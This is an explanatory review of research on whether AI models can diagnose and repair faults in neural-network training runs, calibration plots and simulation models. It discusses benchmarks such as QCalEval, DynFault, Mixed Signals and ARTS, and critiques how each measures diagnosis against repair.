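Access to tools helped the models little. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol worked as agents that could open files and run Python for up to twenty turns, and in some trials could also search papers and public code. Claude improved by 0.09 to 0.11 on fine-tuning runs but showed no clear gain elsewhere, and GPT-5.6 Sol didn't improve at all. The agents cost between 2 and 18 times as much as a single answer. In a pilot of 250 attempts, most agents fitted a formula to the curve, but none changed a forecast after writing it down.

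Comparison with other runs also matters when the curve shows the best score a research agent has reached so far. No forecaster that saw only the early part of a single run did better than repeating the last value. When GPT-5.6 Sol saw the early parts of all the runs on each task, it could rank the tasks by how much scores would still improve, and its ranking had a correlation of 0.72 with the true order.

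### What one loss value hides

Even a densely logged loss curve usually shows an average over many examples, and averaging can hide sudden changes. Suppose a network must learn ten skills, each needed for a different tenth of the examples, and the loss on each group drops from 1 to 0 in a single step, one group after another. The average loss then falls by 0.1 at every step, so the curve is a straight line even though the network learned each skill abruptly.

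Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, argue that this happens throughout real training. Looking at the loss on each example separately reveals some of these events, but a single example may need several skills, learned at different times. Their method, POLCA, therefore also divides up the movement of the network's weights:

1. At each saved checkpoint, it finds the directions in which a change to the weights would bend the loss most sharply.
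2. For each example and each direction, it estimates how much of the change in loss came from movement along that direction. This is roughly the slope of the loss in that direction times the distance moved, plus a correction for curvature.
3. It groups the examples whose loss changed at similar times along the same direction.

For a small model that learned to add three-digit numbers, grouping the examples by their ordinary loss curves separated them by the position of the digit in the answer. POLCA also identified the skill of carrying. In 348 + 275, for instance, the tens digit depends both on adding 4 and 7 and on carrying 1 from the units. The loss on that digit combines the two skills, so its ordinary curve doesn't show when the model learned to carry.

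These hidden events are healthy learning, but averaging can also hide damage. If the loss on 1% of the examples rises from 1 to 3, the average rises by only 0.02, and a fall of 0.05 on the other examples would more than offset it. A reviewer with only the average would see steady progress. POLCA can't help such a reviewer, because it needs the network's saved weights as well as the log. Recording the loss separately for different kinds of example is much easier, but it reveals a problem only if somebody has separated out the affected kind.

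### Pictures of loss curves

There seems to be no benchmark that measures how many known faults VLMs catch in pictures of loss curves. The closest work is *Can Large Language Models Detect Methodological Flaws?* (2026), a case study of a published paper on recognising gestures for drone rescue. In that paper's figures, training and test accuracy almost coincide throughout 50 epochs as they rise to more than 99%, and both losses fall to nearly zero. The case study treats this as consistent with a test set that is too similar to the training data.

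The suspicion is reasonable, but the curves can't confirm it. An easy task could produce the same curves even with a good test set. According to the case study, a gap between the curves should also appear early and gradually close, but a gap often starts small and widens as the network memorises its training examples. Comparing the two datasets would show whether the suspicion is correct. One paper also isn't enough to estimate a detection rate or a false alarm rate.

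A VLM would also have to read the image of the curve correctly, and even the best models that Oamen and colleagues tested had trouble with trends and turning points. Anyone with access to the log can avoid these errors by giving the model the numbers instead.

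## How often does a model name the right cause?

In an April 2026 test on plots from quantum computing, the best general-purpose model named the right status for 71% of the plots. After seeing a labelled example of each possible status, it got 90% right. The test scores description and diagnosis separately, and the two scores can be far apart.

### Six questions about one plot

A quantum computer stores information in qubits. Their properties drift, so engineers have to keep measuring and adjusting them, which is called calibration. Each measurement produces a plot, and somebody has to decide whether the measurement worked and what went wrong if it didn't. In *QCalEval*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 243 sets of these plots, 186 from simulations and 57 from real hardware, and asked 18 vision-language models six questions about each set. For all but the first question, the prompt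 explains what the experiment measures and what success looks like.

One example comes from a test of the microwave pulses that control a qubit. Engineers try a range of pulse settings, fit a line to each of two series of measurements, and look for the point where the lines cross, which gives the best setting. In this plot the points are scattered at random and both lines are nearly flat, so the crossing means nothing. GPT-5.4 answered as follows:

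| Question | Scoring | GPT-5.4's answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description: what does the plot show? | Half for plot type and axis scales, half for key visual features | A scatter plot of two datasets with linear fits | 85 |
| Conclusion: which of four broad outcomes is this? | Exact match | "Suboptimal parameters" (correct: "Apparatus issue") | 0 |
| Significance: what does the result imply? | Three key points | Inconclusive, but treats the crossing as meaningful | 8 |
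| Fit: can anyone rely on the fitted curve? | Exact match | "Unreliable" (correct) | 100 |
| Parameters: what are the measured values? | Match within a tolerance | A clear crossing at −0.0117 (correct: no reliable value) | 0 |
| Diagnosis: which status applies? | Exact match | "SUCCESS" (correct: "NO_SIGNAL") | 0 |

GPT-5.4 recognised that the fit was unreliable, but it also took a number from that fit and declared the experiment a success. Cao and colleagues see this as a disconnect between judging the fit and reasoning from it. However, they sent each question as a separate request, so GPT-5.4 gave the diagnosis without access to its verdict on the fit. A reviewing model that answered all six questions in one conversation might notice the contradiction.

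### From description to diagnosis

Most of the models described the plots well but did much worse on conclusion and diagnosis. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 88.5 for description, 57.2 for conclusion and 71.2 for diagnosis. The last two models in this table are versions that NVIDIA trained on calibration plots.

| Model | Description | Conclusion | Diagnosis | Diagnosis with labelled examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
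| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.5 | 57.2 | 71.2 | 89.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.8 | 49.0 | 60.5 | 89.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 90.9 | 52.7 | 61.3 | 81.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 85.6 | 54.3 | 62.1 | 86.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 88.1 | 42.8 | 55.6 | 42.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 86.8 | 39.9 | 50.6 | 33.9 |
| Ising Calibration 1 (from Qwen3.5-35B) | 87.8 | 67.1 | 75.3 | 42.4 |
| Ising Calibration 1.5 (from Gemma 4 31B) | 86.2 | 66.3 | 76.5 | 86.9 |

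These scores can't be compared directly. Part of the description score comes from easy things, such as recognising that an axis is logarithmic. Random guessing would score 25 on the conclusion, which has four options, and between 14 and 50 on the diagnosis, which has two to seven options depending on the experiment.

The conclusion score also seems to understate what the models recognised. Cao and colleagues list kinds of failure for which every general-purpose model scored below 10% on the conclusion, including two in which scans of a resonator (a circuit used to read out a qubit) contain no signal. Yet Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5-35B each gave the right diagnosis for all 15 sets of resonator plots. They recognised the missing signal but assigned it to a different broad outcome than the experts did.

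Some of the broad labels are also debatable. In one case, the software fitted the wrong curve to clean measurements, and the experts labeled the problem "Suboptimal parameters". The diagnosis score therefore better measures whether a model identifies what went wrong.

### Failures that pass for successes

A model can give a wrong diagnosis by blaming the wrong cause for a failure or by missing the failure entirely. In *QCalEval*, 85% of the wrong diagnoses were answers of "success" for experiments that had failed. Gemini 3.1 Pro was wrong on 28.8% of the plots. If the same share applied to its errors, it would have accepted a failed experiment on about 24 of every 100 plots and made other errors on about four.

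Most of the plots show failures, so the models had few chances to make the opposite mistake and reject a good experiment. That explains only part of the 85%, because in most experiments a model could also have chosen the wrong kind of failure.

In one of these cases, GPT-5.4 was given two panels from a test of whether the equipment could tell a qubit's two states apart. The second panel should have shown the qubit after a pulse had changed its state. The measurements fell into two clusters in each panel, split 80/20 in the first and 76/24 in the second, so the pulse had done almost nothing. GPT-5.4 scored 100 for its description and 92 for its account of the result's implications, but its diagnosis was "SUCCESS" because both panels showed two clusters. Finding the cause required comparing the proportions across the panels and knowing that they should differ.

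Gemini 3.1 Pro made a similar mistake with an oscillating signal whose strength repeatedly swelled and faded. This pattern, called beating, means two nearby frequencies are present. Gemini again scored 100 for description and correctly judged the fit unreliable, but then diagnosed the experiment as a success with clear oscillations.

Cao and colleagues conclude that the models see the features but lack the specialist knowledge to interpret them. The scores mostly support this, but a high description score doesn't prove that a model noticed the decisive feature. The checklist for each description has only three to five visual features, and Gemini's analysis of the beating plot never mentioned the beating.

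Accuracy also varied greatly between experiments. Gemini made no diagnostic errors in seven of the 22 experiment families, but got only a third right in a test of how long a qubit keeps its state, where failures look much like successes. Each family has between two and 21 samples, so its score is rough.

### What labelled examples add

Engineers often compare a new plot with old ones whose causes they know. To imitate this, the researchers showed each model one labelled plot for every possible status of the experiment, followed by the new plot. All seven closed models improved at diagnosis, including Claude Opus 4.6 by 28.9 points and Gemini 3.1 Pro by 18.6. Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model from Google, also improved, but most of the other open-weight models got worse. Qwen3.5-35B fell from 50.6 to 33.9, and Qwen3.5-397B, more than ten times as large, fell from 55.6 to 42.4.

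To check whether too many images were to blame, Cao and colleagues varied the number of examples from zero to five on four experiments with five possible statuses each. Gemini's accuracy rose from 44.4 with no examples to 84.7 with five. Kimi-VL, a small open model, rose from 20.6 to 64.6 with one example, then fell to 46.0, 29.6, 26.5 and 20.6 with two, three, four and five. The Qwen models also lost accuracy from the second example onwards. The researchers take these declines as evidence that the number of images isn't the whole problem.

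Kimi-VL's scores suggest a simpler explanation for the jump, which is that the model copies a label from the examples. If the examples always included one with the right label and the model copied a label at random, it would score 100 with one example, then 50, 33, 25 and 20 with two to five. Kimi-VL's scores are close to these from two examples onwards, so its high score with one example may show only that it copied the label. Copying can't explain Gemini's 84.7 with five examples.

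The questions about measured values have a similar weakness. The single example always shows the same kind of success or failure as the new plot, so if its values are marked "Unreliable", that is a strong hint that the new ones are unreliable too. This probably explains part of Gemini's rise from 71.5 to 84.5 on that question.

Even a fair set of examples helps only with causes that someone has already seen and labelled. The researchers had to exclude seven kinds of outcome from this part of the test because they had only one sample of each. A laboratory facing a new fault would have no samples of it at all.

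### What training changed

NVIDIA made its first specialised model, Ising Calibration 1, by training Qwen3.5-35B on artificial calibration plots. The training raised the model's diagnosis score from 50.6 to 75.3 and its score for judging fits from 52.7 to 90.5, while its description score rose by only one point. This is good evidence that the original model's main weakness was interpreting the plots. But the training covered all 22 families in the benchmark, so these scores don't show how the model would handle an unfamiliar experiment.

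In a smaller trial, Cao and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on nine families and tested it on others. Its diagnosis score rose from 61.1 to 70.6, so some of what it learned carried over.

Training did little to help the models use labelled examples. Ising Calibration 1 scored 75.3 on diagnosis without examples but only 42.4 with them. NVIDIA (2026) released version 1.5 in July, based on Gemma 4 31B, and it scores 86.9 on diagnosis with examples. In its announcement, NVIDIA describes this version as 87% better than its predecessor at using examples. The gain seems to come from the change of base model, because Gemma averaged 81.2 with examples both before and after NVIDIA trained it. Training improved Gemma's extraction of values but made its written analyses worse.

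The announcement also calls version 1.5 comparable to Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but gives no scores for either. Both are newer than the closed models in the table and may well score higher than them.

### Finding faults in training code

A model that reviews a neural network can often read both the code and the results. *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, June 2025) tested GPT-4, an OpenAI model now several generations old, on 22 faulty training programs. Thirteen contained a single planted fault, such as a bad learning rate or the wrong loss function, and nine came from people who had asked for help on the programming site Stack Overflow.

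GPT-4 received the code and a short description of the task, and listed possible faults. The researchers matched its answers to fault types by hand and calculated two scores:

recall = (true faults that it named) / (all true faults)

precision = (true faults that it named) / (all faults that it named)

If a program has three faults and the model names five, two of them correctly, its recall is 2/3 and its precision is 2/5.

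On the planted faults, GPT-4 always named the true cause (recall 1.00), but about two thirds of the causes it named were wrong (precision 0.36). On the real faults, its recall fell to 0.62, with a precision of 0.42. For one Stack Overflow program, it named the bad learning rate in only one of ten attempts. It may have seen some of the Stack Overflow answers in training, so its recall on faults it hasn't seen could be lower than 0.62.

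Older diagnostic tools did much worse, with the best reaching a recall of 0.31 on both the planted faults and the full set. Most of these tools watch measurements from the training run and apply rules or a trained classifier, whereas GPT-4 worked from the code. GPT-4 also had an advantage because it gave 6.5 answers per program on average, and recall doesn't penalise wrong guesses. Precision would matter more to someone who had to investigate every suggestion. All 22 programs were faulty, so the test didn't measure how many faults GPT-4 would report in a sound one.

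### When several causes are right

Kim and colleagues also tested whether each program had only one correct diagnosis. Starting from the faulty version, they changed one setting at a time, trained each new version ten times, and kept building on the best ones. Any version that performed at least as well as the known fix counted as an alternative fix. They found an average of 69 alternatives for each planted fault and 28 for each real one. For a network that recognised handwritten digits and had badly chosen starting weights, they found 291.

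They then compared GPT-4's answers with whichever fix matched best. GPT-4's recall over all 22 programs rose from 0.84 to 0.91, and its precision from 0.39 to 0.46. The best older tool, DeepFD, rose more, from 0.31 to 0.61.

The new scores are fairer to a reviewer that recommends a different but equally good change. But they measure diagnosis less well, because a change can make up for a fault without correcting its cause. If the learning rate is too low, for example, training for longer may give the same final accuracy as raising it. A reviewer that blamed the length of training would then get credit, even though the learning rate was the planted fault.

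Kim and colleagues tested a 2023 model on small networks, and newer research has studied somewhat different problems. *CRANE-LLM* (2026) gives language models information from a running machine-learning notebook to help them predict and diagnose crashes, whereas the programs in Kim and colleagues' test didn't crash but performed badly. In the Tea Leaves benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol did well at matching curves to code changes, but it only had to choose between two options.

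### Different faults, similar metrics

Code matters so much partly because different faults can look similar in a training log. Jahan (2026), in *Deep4ge*, recorded 14,227 training runs of 59 small networks from Stack Overflow. Of these runs, 9,845 had a planted fault from one of seven categories. Each epoch's log contains the training and validation loss and accuracy, and 26 other measurements of things like weights and gradients. Jahan tested two conventional classifiers, a random forest and a logistic regression, but no language models.

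On a typical loss curve, only some of the faults stood out:

- **Activation functions:** the loss hadn't converged after 18 epochs.
- **Loss function:** the loss settled on a different scale.
- **Hyperparameters, such as the learning rate:** the loss started high but recovered within about seven epochs.
- **Starting weights:** the loss took until about epoch 13 to recover.
- **Layers, optimiser and regularisation:** the loss stayed close to that of a sound run throughout.

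A reviewer with only the loss curve would therefore struggle to notice faults in the last group, let alone name them. The random forest, which used all 30 measurements, told faulty runs from sound ones with a balanced accuracy of 56.8%, compared with 50% for guessing.

The way Jahan selected the faults helps explain this. Jahan kept a fault if it changed accuracy by a statistically significant amount of at least half a standard deviation over 15 training runs. A difference of that size can be detected over many runs, but the accuracies of single faulty and sound runs overlap heavily. If the two sets of accuracies follow bell curves of the same width, half a standard deviation apart, the best possible cut-off on accuracy sorts only about 60% of runs correctly, though it would do better for faults with larger effects.

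On runs already known to be faulty, the random forest identified the category of fault with a balanced accuracy of 46.5%, compared with 14.3% for guessing. It did best on faults in the starting weights, with an F1 score of 0.70 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect). It scored 0.08 on optimiser faults and 0.00 on activation faults, which it often misclassified as optimiser faults.

The activation result is surprising because those faults had one of the most unusual loss curves. A curve can clearly show that something is wrong without showing which fault caused it. The small number of activation runs (312) may also have contributed.

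### Recognising the program instead of the fault

A classifier can name faults accurately without having learned anything about them. Suppose 80% of the faulty runs of program A have a layer fault, and 80% of those of program B have the wrong loss function. A classifier that recognised the program from its metrics and named that program's most common fault would be right 80% of the time. It couldn't use this method on a program it hadn't seen before.

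Jahan tested for this in a second study, *Evaluation-Strategy Gap in Fault Diagnosis of Deep Learning Programs* (2026). Its dataset, DynFault, contains 5,542 faulty runs of 38 programs. A logistic regression classified runs into four kinds of fault using only their first five epochs. Its balanced accuracy was 46.9% when the training data included other runs of the same programs. On programs absent from the training data, accuracy fell to 27.9%, which is within the margin of error of the 25% expected from guessing.

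Two further checks support the shortcut explanation. The same measurements predicted with 62% accuracy which of the 38 programs a run came from. Jahan then shuffled the fault labels among the runs of each program, so that the measurements could no longer reveal the true fault. With six kinds of fault to choose from, the classifier still scored 41%, compared with 47% with the real labels and 17% for guessing. Most of its accuracy above guessing therefore came from differences in how common each fault was in each program.

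The gap was even larger for the more flexible classifiers in two existing diagnostic tools, which both scored above 65% on familiar programs and 32% on new ones. One of the tools was DeepFD, the runner-up to GPT-4 in Kim and colleagues' test.

Detecting that a run had become unstable was much easier than naming the cause. After one epoch, a classifier ranked an unstable run above a stable one 92% of the time, even on new programs. But in 96% of the unstable runs, the loss had already exploded during that epoch, so the classifier was mostly recognising instability that was already visible.

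DynFault, like Deep4ge, tests classifiers, not language models. A poor result from a simple classifier doesn't prove that the metrics lack the necessary information, because a better method might extract more. A language model can also use the code and background knowledge about training, which these classifiers didn't have. But it faces the same problem when two faults produce the same log, and it could take a similar shortcut if a program and its usual bugs were in its training data. Tests of how well it diagnoses faults should therefore include programs that can't have been in that data.

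### Explaining errors in simulation models

Current language models do well when the error is written out in the material they receive. Metcalf and Schoenberg (2026), in *BEAMS*, tested this with system dynamics models, which use equations to describe how quantities such as populations change over time. The language model received a system dynamics model with known errors and had to identify the variables with faulty equations and explain what was wrong with each. It failed the test if it missed any of the errors.

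Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed all seven tests. The weakest models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, passed five. With so few tests, one more failure lowers a score by 14 percentage points, so the ranking means little. The scoring also credits known errors and doesn't appear to penalise false accusations, so a model could pass by listing many suspicions, much as GPT-4 could reach a high recall.

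Correcting the errors was much harder. When the same language models ran inside a tool that had to repair the simulation model, none passed more than three of the seven tests, and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed none. The tool has to return a complete model in a strict format, which may account for some of the failures. Metcalf and Schoenberg suggest giving the tool the written explanation of the errors as a starting point.

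## Do the recommended fixes work?

Recommended fixes often restore performance, but a working fix doesn't show that the model found the fault. Many tests don't measure whether the fixes work. QCalEval covers only the diagnosis, and Oza and colleagues never ran the repairs that Gemini proposed for the planted faults in CFD Forge. Studies that do run the repairs show that a model can fix a result while blaming the wrong cause, or identify the cause but fail to fix the result.

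### Four causes of a flat loss

Suppose a network sorts images into ten classes and its training loss stays at 2.30 for the first 300 steps. That is the natural logarithm of 10, the loss of a network that gives every class the same probability, so the network has learned nothing yet. A reviewer who reports this has read the curve correctly, but at least four causes could produce the same curve, and each needs a different response.

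The run may still be in warm-up, with the learning rate climbing from zero. If so, nothing is wrong, and the right response is to wait. If the rate climbs linearly over 2,000 steps, the first 300 steps add up to only about 22 steps at the full rate (300² / (2 × 2,000) = 22.5).

The learning rate may also be too low for the whole run, in which case raising it should help. *Deep Learning Interviews* (2022) warns that lowering the rate, a common response to a plateau, can make matters worse when the rate is already very low.

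A third possibility is dead units. Many networks use ReLU units, which output zero whenever their input is negative. If a unit's input is negative for every example, the unit passes back no gradient and stops learning. Large early steps can cause this. *Analyzing & Reducing the Need for Learning Rate Warmup in GPT Training* (2024) multiplied a small image network's learning rate by 8 or 128 for the first five epochs. Many units died permanently, and training four times as long did not restore the lost accuracy. The usual remedy is to restart from new weights with smaller first steps.

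Finally, a bug may have scrambled the labels so that they no longer match the images, in which case the data code has to be repaired. Training for longer can seem to work, because a network can memorise random labels. *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* (2024) trained a small network to do this with images of handwritten digits. The training loss would eventually fall, but accuracy on new images would stay near 10%.

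| Cause | Remedy | Effect of a wrong remedy | Cheap test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up still under way | Wait | Raising the rate can kill units or make training unstable | Print the current learning rate and compare it with the planned maximum |
| Learning rate too low | Raise it | Lowering it slows learning further | Run 100 steps at ten times the rate from the same weights |
| Dead units | Restart with new weights and smaller first steps | Training for longer wastes time, and raising the rate can kill more units | Count the units that output zero for every example in a large batch |
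| Scrambled labels | Repair the data code | Training for longer leads to memorisation | Look at 20 images with their labels |

Training on a single batch of 32 images also helps separate the last two causes, because a healthy network can memorise 32 images even with scrambled labels, but a mostly dead one can't.

The learning rate can also be too high. In *Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior* (2022), a deep image network trained at a high rate without warm-up made no progress in training accuracy before epoch 25, whereas with warm-up it reached 75% by then. *DeepDiagnosis* (2021), which describes a tool that matches training symptoms to fixes, lists both a high and a low learning rate as possible causes of a mostly dead network. A reviewer could therefore correctly blame the learning rate and still recommend changing it in the wrong direction.

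### Predicting what each cause would do

A reviewer choosing between possible causes has to predict what each would produce, which is difficult for language models. In *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (2026), Gogleva, Charman and colleagues gave seven models simulated organisms, each with 20 genes and one hidden fault. The models could raise, lower or block the activity of genes and observe the effects. They then named the fault before proposing a change to make the organism healthy. The seven models included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1, and all are older than the current best models.

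Opus 4.6 restored 20 of 20 medium-difficulty organisms to health but named the fault in only 11. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also restored all 20 and named the fault in 7. Every model restored more organisms than it diagnosed.

This is possible because a change later in the causal chain can compensate for an earlier fault. Suppose gene A is stuck on and activates gene B, which produces the symptom. If a model wrongly identifies B as the fault, blocking B still removes the symptom, and the organism looks healthy even though A is still stuck on. If A also causes damage that nobody measures, that damage remains.

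The models had usually collected the evidence they needed. For 43 organisms, several faults fitted the first observation, but a further experiment could distinguish them. In 91% of sessions on these organisms, the model ran such an experiment before naming a fault, yet it named the right one in only 30% of those sessions.

To find out why, the researchers gave the models complete records of earlier investigations, with two possible causes for each. When the records included the expected results of every experiment under each cause, the models chose correctly 88 to 100% of the time. When the models had to work out the expected results themselves, they chose correctly 51 to 74% of the time. A reviewer of training runs might therefore do better with a written list of what each fault should look like, though this experiment didn't test training runs.

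Models that had both raised and lowered the faulty gene's activity diagnosed it correctly 71% of the time, compared with 4% for those that had changed it in only one direction. The extra test may have helped, or the models may have tested a gene more thoroughly because they had already identified it as a likely cause.

### Repairing networks that read brain signals

In *Mixed Signals*, Varam, Aminosharieh Najafi and Atienza tested diagnosis and repair together in November 2026, using Claude Opus 5.5 and two open-weight models, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The models had to repair a small network by editing its 2,730 weights directly, without gradient descent or any other iterative fitting. The network classified EEG recordings, which measure the brain's electrical activity through scalp electrodes. For example, one version distinguished open eyes from closed eyes, and another distinguished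 left fist movements from right.

The researchers planted one of four faults in each healthy network:

| Fault | What the researchers changed | Visible in the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Hot filter | Multiplied one filter by 20 | Yes |
| Shifted bias | Added 3 to one output's bias | Yes |
| Swapped outputs | Exchanged the two class outputs | No |
| Mirrored electrodes | Exchanged left and right electrodes in every spatial filter | No |

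The models knew that the network had one fault and how accurate it had been before, but not what the fault was. In some runs they received no feedback. In others they could test their edits up to 30 times. Each test returned only the network's balanced accuracy on 128 recordings, which varied by about four percentage points by chance. The score for a repair was the share of the lost accuracy that it won back:

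recovery = (accuracy after repair − accuracy with fault) / (accuracy before fault − accuracy with fault)

If a fault lowers accuracy from 0.80 to 0.50 and a repair raises it to 0.74, the recovery is 0.24 / 0.30 = 0.8.

With feedback, Opus recovered 0.99 on average over the four faults, DeepSeek 0.96 and GLM 0.58. GLM used up its budget before finishing most of its runs. Ordinary training on the same practice data recovered 0.40 at best. The researchers also compared the models' edits with random edits of the same size, to check whether just any change would have helped.

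Opus and DeepSeek understood the visible faults. Even without feedback, they recovered 94 to 100% of the lost accuracy and named the exact mechanism in 83 to 100% of runs. Without feedback, no model recovered any accuracy on the invisible faults. With 30 tests, Opus recovered all of it and DeepSeek came close, but no model named swapped outputs or mirrored electrodes in more than 17% of runs. Varam and colleagues conclude that the models found edits that raised the score and happened to cancel the fault.

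A fix could raise the score without correcting the fault, for example when electrodes are mirrored. A network that distinguishes left and right fist movements would receive the signals from each side of the head in the wrong place, so it would tend to give the opposite answer. Swapping its two outputs would restore much of the accuracy but leave the electrodes mirrored. A model could then report that it had repaired swapped outputs, and the higher score would seem to support that diagnosis. With mirrored electrodes, the same fix would probably ruin the accuracy of a network that tells open eyes from closed, because mirroring wouldn't reverse its answers.

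### Knowing the cause in heart recordings

In a second test, the models received the cause of the fault and had to supply only the repair. The network had 941,189 trainable weights and read ECGs, which record the heart's electrical activity. The fault was a common clinical error, swapping the electrodes on the patient's left and right arms. The prompt explained exactly how this changes the signals, and each model had one attempt with 30 passes over practice data.

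The score was the average AUC over five diagnostic categories. AUC is the probability that the network ranks a random recording in a category above a random one outside it. The swap had left the score at 0.766. Opus raised it to 0.870, GLM to 0.788 and DeepSeek to 0.780. A textbook rule that detects swapped electrodes and switches their signals back reached 0.882, so a deterministic check did better than all three models once the cause was known.

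The models did best when they had to find a hidden cause themselves. The researchers trained ECG networks on data in which a recording artifact, such as mains hum, appeared in 98% of the heart-attack cases and 2% of the others. The networks learned to treat the artifact as a sign of a heart attack, and they performed badly on data from a simulated second hospital, where the artifact appeared at random in half of the recordings.

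Opus and GLM correctly named all three artifacts in the test, and DeepSeek named two. No model invented an artifact in a control case whose only problem was that the patients were more seriously ill. But the prompt gave a strong hint by stating that a network shouldn't rely on anything that doesn't come from the heart. Each model ran only once per case, and another language model graded the diagnoses.

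The evidence for these repairs is stronger than a higher score alone, because the researchers also tested the named cause directly. Before the edits, the artifact could flip 75 to 91% of the networks' heart-attack verdicts. After the edits by Opus and GLM, it could flip at most 3%. The AUC for heart-attack detection also rose from 0.67–0.69 to 0.83–0.86 in every case but one. The best edits still did slightly worse than the best standard fixes, but an engineer would think of some of those fixes only after learning the cause.

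### Why a better score doesn't confirm the diagnosis

A successful repair supports a diagnosis only if repairs succeed more often after correct diagnoses than after wrong ones. Among Gogleva and colleagues' medium-difficulty organisms, Opus 4.6 restored all 11 that it had diagnosed correctly and all nine that it hadn't, so its successful repairs weren't evidence that its diagnoses were correct.

In *Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?* (2026), Li, Cai and colleagues found the opposite with Claude Opus 5.5. They gave the model image-recognition networks with faults such as reversed colour channels or flipped filters, which can arise when someone moves a network to a new system. The model could read the weights, run the network up to 50 times and submit an edit. They counted a recovery of at least 0.8 as a repair.

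| Diagnosis | Networks repaired |
|---|---|
| Correct | 115 of 124 |
| Partly correct | 8 of 25 |
| Wrong | 0 of 13 |

The diagnosis was correct in 77% of all cases (124 of 162) and in 93% of cases where the repair succeeded (115 of 123), so a successful repair was good evidence for the diagnosis in this study. The type of fault may explain the difference from the other two studies. It is easy to reverse the answers of a network with two outputs, but few edits would happen to cancel a flipped filter deep inside an image network.

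Even so, a fix could count as a repair while another fault remained. In some cases, the researchers inverted the images and stored one layer's weights in the wrong order. Correcting only the inversion gave a recovery of 0.92 to 0.97, well above the threshold for a repair.

Li and colleagues also compared the agent with several alternatives. Ordinary fine-tuning damaged healthy networks, whereas the agent left all 21 of them unchanged. After the main experiments, the researchers wrote a script that tested for the faults they had planted. The script repaired 30 of 48 faulty networks, and the agent repaired 33. Of 15 networks with five new types of fault, the agent repaired all 15 and the unchanged script repaired four. This comparison favours the agent because the researchers deliberately chose faults that the script didn't cover, but it shows that the agent could diagnose faults that nobody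 had written a test for.

### A plate with a hole

*OpenPINN/PINO* (Wang, Lu et al., November 2026) describes a diagnostic agent that reviewed a physics-informed network trained to predict how a steel-like plate with a hole deforms when pulled from one side. After 10,000 training steps, the loss was 2.19 × 10²², only 1.6% below its starting value. The network predicted movements of around a tenth of a metre, while a conventional simulation gave about a hundredth of a millimetre.

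The agent's automatic checks marked the run as unhealthy. Its written report included suggestions to check the scale of the residuals, examine how the network enforced the forces on the edges, and add a trusted reference solution, but it did not identify the cause. A researcher followed the suggestion about scale and attributed the failure to numerical overflow in the optimiser, Adam.

Adam divides each step by the square root of a running average of squared gradients. A standard 32-bit floating-point number can't exceed about 3.4 × 10³⁸, so the square of any gradient above roughly 1.8 × 10¹⁹ overflows to infinity. Dividing by infinity gives a step of zero, so the affected weights stop changing. This is another cause of a flat loss, and raising the learning rate wouldn't help because the step would still be zero.

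The researcher rescaled the problem so that its quantities had manageable sizes, and left the network and the Adam settings unchanged. Over three runs, the relative error in the movements fell from about 36,500 to between 0.76 and 0.78. Since only the scales changed, this is good evidence that the original scales caused the failure. The result was still poor, because predicting that the plate doesn't move would give a relative error of 1.

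In a second review, the agent pointed to large residuals in the horizontal force balance and at the edge of the hole. In response, the researcher continued training with L-BFGS, an optimiser that estimates the curvature of the loss. The final errors were 3.5%, 4.1% and 6.3%, all below the 10% target.

It is much less clear that the agent's second diagnosis led to this improvement. The researcher changed the optimiser, used four times as many training points, stopped redrawing them at every step and trained for longer. Wang and colleagues report no run that kept Adam, followed different advice or was done without a diagnosis. L-BFGS also helped on their unrelated Burgers problem, where removing it raised the error from 1.2% to 4.5%. An experienced researcher might well have tried it without the agent's report.

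### Was it the idea or the code?

A research agent can abandon a good idea because a coding error gave it a bad score. Juneja, Jain and colleagues built ARTS to prevent this (*Learning the ARTS of Search for Automated Discovery*, June 2026). In ARTS, OpenAI's o3 proposes experiments and Gemini 3 Flash writes and runs the code. When a new experiment scores more than 20% below the one it builds on, o3 must inspect it and decide whether the idea or the implementation was at fault. If o3 decides the implementation was at fault, the next experiment must pursue the same kind of idea with corrected instructions.

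Several of o3's diagnoses were specific enough to check. In a task to classify brain activity, using more of each patient's recording raised the error from 0.963 to 1.237. o3 found duplicate recording numbers in the data split and code that wrongly averaged probabilities instead of raw scores. In a task on eye disease, a network scored exactly zero although its training loss was falling. o3 blamed a high learning rate for erasing what the network had learned in earlier training. The next run trained only the final layer at first, then the whole network at a much lower rate, and scored 0.92.

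A higher score after a fix doesn't always show that the diagnosis was right. In a task on finding ink in scanned scrolls, o3 noticed from the log that the validation set was empty. The score later rose from 0.165 to 0.479, but by then the system had also added a second scroll fragment to the training data. There is no score for the validation repair alone, so the extra data could account for the whole gain.

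Another run on the brain-activity task has a similar problem. Two variants of a network did worse than the original, and o3 concluded from their still-falling validation error that they needed more training. Training them for longer would have tested this, but the next successful experiment returned to the original network and blended pairs of training examples, which lowered the error from 0.557 to 0.527.

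### Missing controls

Juneja and colleagues compared ARTS as a whole with three other search methods, and it scored highest on 16 of 22 tasks. But ARTS had o3 as its adviser, while the other methods used Gemini 3 Flash for both reasoning and coding. When the researchers replaced o3 with Gemini 3 Flash on two hard tasks, ARTS lost its advantage. On the scroll task it scored 0.116, compared with 0.309 to 0.549 for the other methods. On language modelling its loss was 4.633, worse than the 3.986 of a simple search that always builds on its latest experiment. Much of ARTS's advantage may therefore come from o3.

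The researchers also removed parts of ARTS one at a time. Its normalised score on the brain-activity task fell from 0.81 to 0.47 without the "audit", a study of the data, metric and starting code done before the first experiment. But they didn't test a version without the later diagnoses of failed experiments, so it's unknown how much those contribute.

Kim and colleagues used random search as a control in their 2025 study of faulty training programs. Random search tries different settings without diagnosing anything, so any tool that recommends fixes should at least do better. AutoTrainer, which looks for symptoms such as vanishing gradients and tries a fixed list of remedies, often did worse. GPT-4 did better than random search, and its repairs scored 82% higher than those of the next-best method.

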